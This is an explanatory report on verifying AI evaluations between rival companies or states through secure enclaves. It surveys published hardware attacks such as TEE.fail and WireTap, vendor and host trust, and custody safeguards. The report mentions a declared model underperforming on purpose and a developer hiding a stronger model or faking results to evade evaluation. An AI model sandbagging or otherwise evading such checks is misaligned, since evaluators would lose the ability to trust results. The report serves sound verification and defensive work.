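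A model needs a full test after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or the addition of a new adapter, because either can add an ability or remove a safeguard while leaving most of the weights almost unchanged. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a way to show that one model descends from another by comparing samples of weights from the same positions in both. An enclave could run this comparison without revealing the weights. The comparison would confirm that Alder's update came from the tested model, but not that the update is equally safe.

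A change to the system prompt, filters or tools requires rerunning only the tests that depend on what changed. If Birch measured the model's ability without filters, a new filter doesn't affect the result, but a new code-execution tool may.

Frequent retesting also gives the developer more attempts to pass, so the registry should show failed tests too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and suggests chips that require regular evaluations during training and stop training if the model exceeds a limit.

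### Models outside the agreement

All of these methods start from a model that the developer has declared. Alder could submit its public model, serve that same model to every customer, and keep a stronger one for its own staff. Every commitment would match, and comparing answers wouldn't reveal the stronger model, because Birch can't send questions to a service it doesn't know about. A declared model that underperforms on purpose is a different problem, because in that case the evaluator at least has the right weights.

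Even inspecting a known data centre may not be enough. Gloria Z notes that the host can run another model in a second virtual machine beside the attested one. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of them. Those 100 GPUs would take about 116 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the strict training limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

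Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. These checks make it harder to hide work on known machines, but they can't find an undeclared data centre. Birch can therefore conclude that one model did not reach the threshold, but not that Alder has no model that would.

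## Choosing who hosts the machine, and attacks open to the host

Every check described so far relies on a signing key inside the processor. The host is best placed to steal that key because it can open the machine, attach equipment and control the software around the enclave. In 2025, researchers took such a key from a fully updated Intel server with equipment costing less than $1,000. The developer and the evaluator therefore have to choose the host carefully, and they often have to add physical safeguards to the chip's own protections.

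### What the chip vendors leave out

Vendors design server enclaves to stop hostile software, and assume that the data centre's operator keeps attackers away from the machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes a malicious administrator, who controls the host's software, from a physical attacker, who can also read and change the signals between the machine's parts. Vendors claim to protect against the administrator, but not against most attacks that require opening the machine.

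Intel and AMD repeated this position in October 2025, when the researchers published their attack, TEE.fail. Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), "since physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

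Against software attacks, Intel (2025) expects its memory protection to keep data secret, detect changes and prevent replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the data. Against a physical attacker, Intel promises only partial secrecy, partial or no detection of changes depending on the mode, and no protection from replay.

NVIDIA promises somewhat more protection against physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" in the threats that NVIDIA addresses but excludes "sophisticated" ones. One goal is to stop a device attached to the memory connection from reading data. But NVIDIA leaves the protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail reads data from the connection between that processor and its memory.

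In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers could easily have thought so too, since ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present enclaves as equal to a machine on the customer's own premises. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) gives examples of cloud and AI companies making such statements. The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's buildings but not every administrator, but it is poorly suited to a model evaluation in which the host wants one of the secrets.

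### How TEE.fail works

An interposer sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an attacker observe the signals between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built one for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which the host already has.

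On Intel machines, a small enclave written by Intel holds the key that certifies all other attestation keys. The researchers worked out this key by observing the enclave while it produced a signature, on a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. With the key, they could sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, without using an enclave.

The researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any secret from a GPU. The software that checks the GPU can be trusted only if the processor's report is genuine, so when that report is false, nothing proves that the GPU belongs to the machine. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, and a programming notebook and a language-model chat interface both passed NVIDIA's check while running without any enclave protection.

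Suppose Birch hosts the evaluation of Alder's model. Birch extracts the signing key from its server and signs a report that contains the agreed measurement, Alder's nonce and a public key that Birch created on an ordinary computer. The signature, firmware version and measurement all look right to Alder, so it sends the key that decrypts its weights. If Alder is the host, it can steal Birch's questions in the same way. It can also run a tamer model and sign a false record of the result.

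Protecting the attestation key would not be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from an enclave running Secret, a blockchain service, and used it to obtain a master key shared across the service's whole network. In an evaluation, the corresponding target is the private key that the enclave creates at launch to receive the weights and the questions.

On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine. This is less damaging than extracting the chip's own attestation key, as they did on Intel, but the underlying weakness is the same, so switching to AMD would not fix it.

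### Why the memory encryption leaks

Both vendors' memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats at the same address.

Suppose a grading program writes "right" or "wrong" to the same place in memory after each question. The ciphertexts below are invented.

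| Question | Value written | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 9c… |
| 2 | Wrong | 41… |
| 3 | Right | 9c… |
| 4 | Right | 9c… |

The observer learns that questions 1, 3 and 4 had the same outcome. If they know the outcome of any one question, they know all four. Intel's paper calls this a dictionary attack, because the observer gradually builds a dictionary that translates ciphertext into data. The attack works best on data with few possible values. A signing program can expose its key if it uses a few bits of the key at a time to choose an entry from a short list, because an observer who recognises the chosen entry learns those bits.

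Intel encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so a whole block has to repeat before the observer can recognise it. A block of weights that crosses the connection only once reveals very little. Intel says its scheme works well when an attacker sees the ciphertext once, for example after stealing memory modules from a switched-off machine.

The usual remedy is to mix a new number into the encryption every time. NVIDIA does this for messages between the processor and the GPU, using a 96-bit number that changes with each message, so identical messages look different once encrypted. Both ends can keep track of the number by counting messages. This is harder for memory, because the processor may read any block at any time and needs the number it used to encrypt that block. Storing a 96-bit number for every 64 bytes of data would take up 19% more memory, and the processor would also have to prevent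 an attacker from restoring old numbers.

Earlier Intel enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption, but only for a small area of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave it up on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel told them that a microcode update couldn't restore it on current processors. Microcode controls how a processor carries out instructions, but the encryption engine is a fixed circuit between the processor and its memory. The researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

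Programmers can protect particular secrets by adding fresh random data each time they write a secret to memory. Intel notes that adding random data only once makes the attacker's dictionary larger but doesn't prevent the attack. The method suits keys and scores better than a whole evaluation program, because it needs extra memory and someone has to find every sensitive value.

### Other attacks on enclaves

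TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory. Test equipment maker Keysight (2025) describes both: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively records memory traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, tampers with it. According to Particle News' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, WireTap took about 45 minutes to recover a key. Intel also declared WireTap out of scope. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) reports that Intel advises keeping servers in physically secure places.

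BadRAM, an earlier attack, used altered memory modules to make two addresses refer to the same location in memory. Software could then change data that the enclave protected at one address by writing to the other. Firmware can check for such duplicates at start-up, and Intel's does so before enabling enclaves.

Guarding the building does not prevent software attacks, because the host's administrators can carry them out remotely. ANSSI lists many such attacks, and a timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, which in 2024 recovered model weights from repeated ciphertext. AMD's Zen 5 processors can now hide ciphertext from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues could still read it from the memory connection.

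Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to an attack in which a cloud host watches how an enclave uses shared caches and infers what data it is processing. The attack works when the program reads different parts of memory depending on a secret. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. Anyone preparing an evaluation image should check the tokenizer, because it may look up pieces of each secret question in a table.

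An attacker may not need to control the host. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, carried out an attack with only the access of an ordinary customer with one GPU on a shared server. Their program timed its own reads from main memory, which slowed down when a language model on another GPU was moving data. From these delays, they could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (correlation 0.99) and distinguish refusals from other answers with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. In a safety test, knowing which answers were refusals could reveal much of the result.

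The attack needs a model that constantly moves data between its GPU and main memory. It worked on only about two thirds of fresh runs, and it failed against a production system whose transfers came in bursts. Encryption doesn't hide the timing that the attack relies on, but the developer and the evaluator can avoid the attack by reserving the whole server.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What is lost | Fixed? |
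|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Memory modules | About $10 | Integrity of AMD enclaves and their reports | Yes, by AMD firmware |
| WireTap (2025) | Inside of a DDR4 server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key | No, out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Inside of a DDR4 server | About $50 | Secrecy of memory and trust in attestation | No, out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Inside of a DDR5 server and its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and keys inside AMD enclaves | No, out of scope |
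| CacheWarp (2023) | Host software | None | Integrity of AMD confidential virtual machines | Yes for SEV-SNP, by microcode |
| Heckler (2024) | Host software | None | Correct running of programs in Intel and AMD enclaves | Yes, mainly by Linux updates |
| TDXdown (2024) | Host software | None | Secrets revealed by counting instructions on Intel TDX | Partly, by an Intel update |
| HyperTheft (2024) | Host software | None | Model weights | Partly, by hiding ciphertext on newer AMD chips |
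| AMD microcode flaw (2025) | Host administrator | None | Trust in the processor itself | Yes, by AMD updates |
| TDXRay (2026) | Host software | None | Data that affects which memory a program reads | Only by changing the program |
| Cross-GPU timing (2026) | Another GPU on the same server | Price of renting it | Answer lengths and refusals | Avoidable by reserving the server |

The parties should require the latest firmware, but it will stop only the attacks vendors have agreed to address. ANSSI notes that attackers have regularly circumvented enclaves in the ten years since enclaves appeared, and that AMD doesn't claim to prevent several kinds of side channel. ANSSI still recommends enclaves as an additional layer of defence, because they make attacks by an administrator harder.

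### Which GPU data is encrypted

A large model is in the GPU's own memory for most of the evaluation, and the main processor's encryption doesn't apply there. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, describes everything inside an H100 GPU as unencrypted, but NVIDIA's papers mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

NVIDIA's more specific documents strongly suggest that the H100, H200 and B200 do not encrypt data in GPU memory, so a developer should assume that weights stored there are unencrypted. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the H100's memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, and describes barriers that block access to it from outside. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) mention encryption between a GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU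 package.

| Connection | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted in the multi-GPU mode | One GPU per virtual machine |
| GPU to its own memory | No encryption documented | No encryption documented | Encrypted |

An attacker would have to get inside the chip package to tap an H100's memory, which is much harder than placing a device under a removable memory module. That is probably enough to stop a rival company, but a state with its own chip laboratories might succeed.

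NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is a more immediate concern on Hopper. When several GPUs run one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, and sometimes weights, over it. NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode for speed. A developer who distrusts the host should use a single Hopper GPU, if the model fits, or a Blackwell system that encrypts NVLink.

The available software may lag behind the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited the B200 to one GPU per confidential virtual machine. The parties should check the current notes before they order machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that protects the GPUs and the links between them as one unit.

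A small model could run entirely on the main processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues argue in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that this can be more secure than using a GPU, and Intel encrypts the link between two processors in one server. But the weights would then pass repeatedly through the memory connection that TEE.fail taps, so avoiding the GPU makes sense against hostile software but not against a host that can open the machine.

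### Comparing the hosts

ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to switch to one they trust, or to use their own hardware in a guarded place. In a double-blind evaluation, however, if one side hosts the machine on its own hardware, the other side faces the same risk of attack by the host.

| Host | What the host could steal or fake | Most useful safeguards | When it makes sense |
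|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Questions, grading code and the result | Evaluator's seals, cameras and staff on site | The evaluator can replace the questions |
| Evaluator | Weights, inference code and the result | Developer's staff on site, a power cut-off, and destruction of the drives and processors | The developer already trusts the evaluator's building |
| Cloud company | Both sides' secrets and the result | A reserved server, proof of location and a list of approved chips | Friendly audits, and rivals with moderately valuable secrets |
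| Neutral site | Both sides' secrets and the result | Seals and escorts from both sides | Repeated tests of valuable models |
| Joint custody | Nothing, unless one side evades the other or they collude | Two locks, separate cameras and a jointly chosen machine | Unreleased models of rivals or states |

A leak usually does the least harm when the developer hosts the machine, because the evaluator can write new questions but the developer can't recall stolen weights. However, the developer benefits from a good score and could use its access to the machine to fake one. The evaluator should therefore post its own staff on site for any result that others will rely on, such as evidence that a model is safe to release.

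If the evaluator hosts the machine, the evaluator could get the whole model with one successful attack. A government institute may have secure buildings and cleared staff, but a rival company should not expect a developer to let it host the machine. The developer could limit the loss by supplying an older model, but the results would then be weak evidence about the current one.

A cloud company's staff have less to gain from either side's secrets, and a large data centre has guards and maintenance records. These advantages disappear if the cloud company also owns the model or has a financial stake in one side. Even an independent company may control part of the enclave's software. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud's ready-made confidential virtual machines let customers verify every start-up step, because the company supplied the initial firmware. Renting a whole physical server and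 installing the agreed image avoids this problem but requires expert staff.

A neutral host, such as an auditor, a university or a national laboratory in a third country, could keep a machine for many evaluations. This spreads the cost of guards and cameras, but each side has to trust the host's staff or send its own. A small organisation may be easy to break into even if it has no stake in the result.

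Under **joint custody**, the two sides put the machine in a room that opens only when both use their keys, and each installs its own cameras. Neither has to rely on promises from the other or from a third party. This is the best choice for two rivals with unreleased models, such as Alder and Birch, if the test is important enough to justify the staff. It is slow because every repair needs people from both companies.

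### Proving the location and guarding the machine

After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues observed enclave users adopting two safeguards: proof of location and lists of approved chips. Proof of location shows that a machine is in a secure data centre rather than in an attacker's workshop. For instance, a cloud company can confirm that the chip identifier in an attestation report belongs to one of its servers. In that case, the proof depends on the company's honesty and the accuracy of its inventory.

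Network timing can provide a rough check on the machine's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within a millisecond of the request must come from less than 100 kilometres away. But this only locates whoever holds the key, and a host that has copied the key can answer from nearby while the machine is somewhere else.

A list of approved chips is stricter, because the verifier refuses to send secrets to any other chip. It would stop Birch from impersonating the agreed machine with a key taken from another server. The list should also include the GPUs, since Chuang and colleagues could use a GPU report from another computer. But the list fails if someone copied an approved chip's key before the chip was listed or during a later repair. The machine therefore needs continuous protection, starting before the evaluation. Schneier's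 post describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so even a short unescorted visit could be long enough to carry it out.

Alder and Birch could guard a jointly held machine as follows:

1. They buy the server through a seller that neither controls, and both are present when it arrives.
2. Specialists from both companies open it, look for added devices, and record the identifiers of the processors and GPUs. The equipment in TEE.fail should be visible to someone who knows the normal layout, though a state could probably hide something smaller.
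3. They close the case, and each applies its own numbered seals. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows afterwards that someone has opened the case.
4. Each company records the room with its own camera and stores the recording elsewhere.
5. Both inspect the seals immediately before they release their keys, because discovering a broken seal after the test would not bring the weights back.
6. If anyone opens the room or the case during the test, an alarm cuts the power. The temporary keys that protect the enclave's memory disappear with it.
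7. Escorts from both companies accompany every technician, and the two sides repeat the inspection after any repair.

When the test ends, the developer and evaluator erase the keys, switch the machine off and destroy its drives. If they won't use the server again, they can destroy the processors too, so that nobody can later extract an attestation key and sign a false record of the test. Destruction can't undo a theft that has already happened, so they should keep the seal numbers, visitor records and camera recordings. Anyone who later judges the result can use these to check who had access to the machine from delivery to destruction.

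## Relying on the chip vendor when the parties are states

Guards and seals keep attackers away from a machine, but they don't protect against the chip vendor, which placed its secrets in the processor before anyone bought it. ANSSI counts the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them as possible attackers, and notes that enclaves are not designed to stop them. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, says that using an enclave in practice means trusting the hardware supplier. Two companies can usually accept this, but two rival states may not, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

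### What a vendor could do, and who would notice

A vendor could create a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and sign valid reports for an enclave that doesn't exist. A list of approved chips helps only if it contains each chip's public key as well as its identifier, because the vendor could certify a second key under the same identifier. Even then, the vendor may have kept a copy of the real chip's secret key, and a report signed with that copy would look exactly like a genuine one.

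The vendor could also sign altered firmware for one machine. The chip would accept this firmware, which could expose the enclave's memory while reporting the usual version number. Comparing firmware hashes might reveal the change, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that firmware may be responsible for measuring itself, so a malicious version could report the honest version's hash. To rule this out, inspectors might have to take the chip apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

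A government has demanded such a signature before. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by writing and signing software that would weaken its passcode protection. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

A subtler method is to weaken the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, the second of which generates random numbers. Anyone who could predict an enclave's random numbers could work out the private key it creates at launch, and then decrypt the weights and questions sent to the enclave.

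An outside inspector would probably miss a weakness in the hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so destroying one to inspect it doesn't show that another is safe.

| Vendor's action | What it makes possible | Could the other side notice? |
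|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key | A valid report for an enclave that doesn't exist | Yes, if it has already recorded the real chip's public key |
| Keep a copy of a chip's secret key | The same, using the real chip's key | No |
| Sign altered firmware | Reading secrets or changing results behind a normal report | Sometimes, by comparing firmware hashes |
| Build in a hidden weakness | Predicting keys or bypassing isolation | Very unlikely |
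| Withhold a patch | Exploiting a known flaw while the chip counts as up to date | Only if someone else finds the flaw |
| Revoke a rival's chips | Making the rival's machines fail attestation | Yes, immediately |

Revocation can't reveal a secret, but it could disrupt a programme of regular inspections. The rival could ignore the vendor's revocation list, but it would then also accept stolen keys that the vendor had revoked.

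### Why companies can accept this more easily than states

Alder and Birch, the two rival companies, buy from the same vendor. That vendor would risk its whole confidential computing business if it cheated one to benefit the other, and the victim could sue. Both companies should still check whether the vendor has a financial interest in the result. NVIDIA, for instance, has invested in AI developers and publishes its own models.

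The vendor's incentives change when one of the parties is a government, which may be able to order the vendor to help, forbid it to tell anyone, and shield it from the consequences. The government may also be a shareholder, as the US government became when it bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025.

A state can also spend far more on one attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a state couldn't economically tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or production the more serious threat. The cost of tampering with many chips gives some reassurance to inspectors who want to limit large training runs, but much less in an evaluation, which may use a single server. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

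### Does the vendor need the host's help?

The usual defence of enclaves is that the vendor and the host would have to collude to get at the secrets. The vendor can certify a false key, but the secrets go to the host's machine, and the host can't certify a key. As long as the two have separate interests, neither can do much alone.

TEE.fail showed that a host can extract an Intel signing key without the vendor's help, which weakens half of this argument. The other half depends on where the server is. Suppose China wants to test an American model with secret questions on a server with American chips.

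If the server is in the United States, the US government has influence over both the chip vendor and the host. It could have the vendor certify a false key, direct China's messages to an ordinary computer, read the questions and sign any result it liked. The attestation check would still succeed, so the separation between vendor and host would give China no real protection.

*If the server is in China,* the American government can't easily redirect messages or install firmware. But China can open the machine, which exposes the American developer's weights to physical attack regardless of the vendor's nationality.

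A third country helps only if neither government controls the host. An American cloud company with a data centre in Switzerland, for example, would be a poor choice, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad.

Under joint custody, a government would have to get past the other side's guards to tamper with the machine. But it might still use a false key if its intelligence service could intercept messages on their way to the room. For this attack, the "host" is whoever receives the messages. The two sides can prevent it by bringing their encrypted files and decryption keys to the room and loading them through a cable that both can see. A false key certified for a computer elsewhere is then useless. A backdoor in the chip could still alter the result, but it could not easily send the weights or questions out of a room with no network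 connection.

Baker and colleagues design for the case in which one government coordinates the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user against an outside verifier. They observe that this rules out many ordinary forms of assurance, because those require trusting at least one of these parties. States should plan for that case unless the machine's location and custody make it implausible.

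### Distrust between the United States and China

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding them would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit. A Chinese cybersecurity industry association had raised similar suspicions about Intel's processors in October 2024, when it called for a security review of the company's products.

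The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, mainly to catch smuggling. Software could check a chip's location by timing its replies to known servers. Ansari rates this as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and cites an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their own GPUs, including their location. Remote shut-down is further away. Ansari says it still needs technical research and calls it politically speculative, because few states would accept a foreign power being able to switch off their computers.

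A location check can reveal where a chip is without revealing what it is computing, so it is not a backdoor. But it can use the same secret key as attestation, and a government that can require one function in a chip by law could require another. NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but a Chinese evaluator cannot confirm it by examining a finished chip.

Using Chinese chips would reverse the problem, putting an American developer's weights at risk. Hygon, whose first server processors used a design licensed from AMD, sells processors that can encrypt virtual machines much as AMD's do, with certificates that lead to Hygon's own root key. In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a design for protecting models on the company's Ascend AI accelerators without trusting the host's processor. If an evaluation used these chips, Hygon and Huawei could do everything in the table above, and a 2017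 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

There are also legal obstacles. The United States restricts exports to both companies, and its Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching American export controls. An American developer would need legal clearance before trying such a test.

### How much confidence researchers have in current enclaves

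Researchers who study verification between states mostly agree that enclaves are suitable for protecting commercial secrets, but not yet against a determined great power. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, including commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to assume it would withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. In the 2025 report, Harack and colleagues want inspectors present when the machine is installed, and states to monitor the supply chain together if possible, so that each state can be more confident that nobody has copied the chip's keys.

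*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes secure methods for basic evaluations as "nearly solved in theory". Scher and Thiergart doubt the hardware, however, because AI chips have not had enough real-world testing. They say a secure replacement, if states need one, could take several years. Until then, states could send inspectors with access to the code or use a data centre that both trust, at a greater risk to secrecy.

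Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about security features inside AI chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. They also point out that hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and that replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore recommend adding checks that don't depend on the chip, such as separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. The replacement cost matters for a treaty covering every large data centre, but much less for an evaluation, because two states could afford to replace one server.

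Ansari says enclave attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments can rely on it. But he argues that, as in nuclear inspections, the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, not that it is impossible. That standard works for catching a state that breaks a limit on training, because the other side can respond afterwards. It is less suitable for protecting weights from theft.

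ANSSI concluded that cloud customers handling highly sensitive data must take the whole hardware and software supply chain into account, and the same applies to states that are parties to a treaty. It also found that no profile under Common Criteria, the usual international basis for certifying security products, covered enclaves that run code remotely. A state therefore can't rely on an independent certificate in place of the vendor's assurances.

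### Running the test on two vendors' chips

The two states could run the same test on an American server and a Chinese one and accept the result only if the two results match. If the American vendor falsifies the result on its server, the Chinese server will give a different one. The states will then know not to rely on the test, though they won't know which vendor cheated.

Running the evaluation on machines from two vendors protects the result but makes the secrets less safe, because both machines now hold the weights and questions. If each vendor independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, there is a 1% chance that both are, which is the only case where they could coordinate a false result. But there is a 19% chance that at least one is dishonest, and one is enough to leak the secrets.

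Scores from untampered servers may also differ slightly because of rounding. If the plan allows small differences, a dishonest vendor can shift a score by that much undetected. In a test for dangerous abilities, the states can agree in advance to use the higher of the two scores, so a vendor gains nothing by lowering the score from its own chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose a design that could also protect the secrets. Every message passes through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor can't send out the weights, because the other processor wouldn't produce the same message. A third country could trust the device if it believed the two blocs wouldn't collude. But the part that compares the outputs needs a physical enclosure that both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside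 the other's. They leave open the technical details of joining the processors.

With existing chips, the states could use multiparty computation between the two servers so that neither vendor alone could read the secrets, but this would be too slow for a large model.

### Several signatures and joint firmware approval

Another approach is to require signatures from both states as well as the vendor. After inspecting a server together, an American and a Chinese authority could each sign its public key, and both sides would reject any key without all three signatures. The vendor could then no longer introduce a false key by itself, but the signatures wouldn't help if it had kept a copy of the matching private key. Gloria Z notes that the parties must trust the key's origin unless the chip derives the key from tiny variations in its own circuits that can't be copied, a method called a physically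 unclonable function.

The states must also decide how many signatures to require. If they add a neutral authority and accept signatures from any two of the three authorities, the neutral authority and either side's authority can together approve a false key. If they require all three signatures, any authority can block the programme by refusing to sign.

A joint body could approve firmware in a similar way. The vendor would show its source code to engineers from both states, who would each compile it, compare hashes and sign the result. The chip would run only firmware signed by the vendor and both states. This would stop a vendor from secretly preparing a version for one machine, though a well-hidden flaw might survive the review. The process would delay urgent patches and require the vendor to reveal code that it now keeps secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes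 a new chip design and an international body that could approve it and coordinate this kind of oversight.

Such a body would need chips that check several signatures. For a single evaluation, the two states can get part of the benefit now by agreeing on one firmware version, recording its hash, installing it together and refusing all updates until the test is over.

The table shows what each remedy would do if one vendor were dishonest and everyone else honest.

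| Dishonest vendor's action | Two vendors' chips, compared results | Several signatures on each key | Joint firmware approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key | Exposes a false result, but not a leak | Prevents it | No help |
| Keep a copy of a secret key | Exposes a false result, but not a leak | No help | No help |
| Sign altered firmware | Exposes a false result, but not a leak | No help | Prevents it, unless reviewers miss the flaw |
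| Build in a hidden weakness | Exposes a false result, but not a leak | No help | No help |
| Withhold a patch | May expose a false result, but not a leak | No help | Reviewers may find the flaw themselves |
| Revoke a rival's chips | The other vendor's server still works, but there is no comparison | Prevents it if revocation needs the same signatures | No help |

A related idea is to require several governments to sign before a large training run can start. Ansari classes it as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when one government doesn't answer. Approving one server's key is simpler, because officials can do it by hand before the test.

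For an evaluation in the next year or two, states would do best to combine joint custody, delivery of secrets in the room, recorded chip keys and frozen firmware. The evaluator should use questions whose disclosure it could accept. The developer should submit only a model whose theft it could tolerate, because none of these measures would detect a copied key or a weakness built into the chip.

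## Open designs and jointly inspected hardware as a replacement for vendor trust

To guard against a copied key or a built-in weakness, two states would have to study the chip's design, watch its keys being created, and check that the factory built the chip as designed. The first step is possible with an open root of trust, a small security processor whose designers publish the circuit design and firmware for anyone to examine. It performs the first checks when a computer starts and holds the keys that sign its reports.

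| Part | How outsiders can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Read and test the published source | Subtle flaws that reviewers miss |
| Firmware | Compile the source and compare hashes | The same |
| Creation of keys | Attend it | Whether the chip really uses the key it reports |
| Manufacture | Destroy sample chips and photograph their layers | Every chip that nobody destroyed |
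| Packaging and delivery | X-rays, seals and escorts | Small changes inside the chip |
| The GPU | Very little, because its design and firmware are closed | Almost everything |

Publishing the hardware design means nobody has to trust a secret one, but they still have to trust the factory. Letting an auditor into the factory helps only those who trust the auditor. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for enclaves in AI governance.

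### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a complete open-source security chip that Google and its partners developed over seven years. The British non-profit lowRISC maintains the design, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures the first version. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chip was on sale in Chromebooks by March 2026, and Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year. OpenTitan's timeline also lists a root of trust from the chip company Rivos, based on a second version of the design called Darjeeling.

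When an OpenTitan chip powers on, a program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next layer of firmware and starts that layer only if the signature is valid. Like NVIDIA's GPUs, the chip also derives keys from its own secret and the hashes of its firmware. In a server, such a chip can check the main processor's firmware before letting the processor start.

OpenTitan lets a buyer take over the right to approve firmware, so the vendor no longer has to sign each update. Two states could hold that right jointly and approve firmware together.

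The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night to find mistakes in the design, and these exercise over 90% of it. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC looked for physical weaknesses in the finished chip, which the nightly tests do not cover. Its staff etched and milled away the packaging, measured signals that could reveal keys, and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause errors at chosen moments, according to the institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. Neither account lists the individual weaknesses or estimates how much effort a successful attack would now take.

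Fraunhofer worked with the design teams and has since joined the project as a testing partner, so a rival state would probably want to repeat the tests. It could, because the test tools are also open source.

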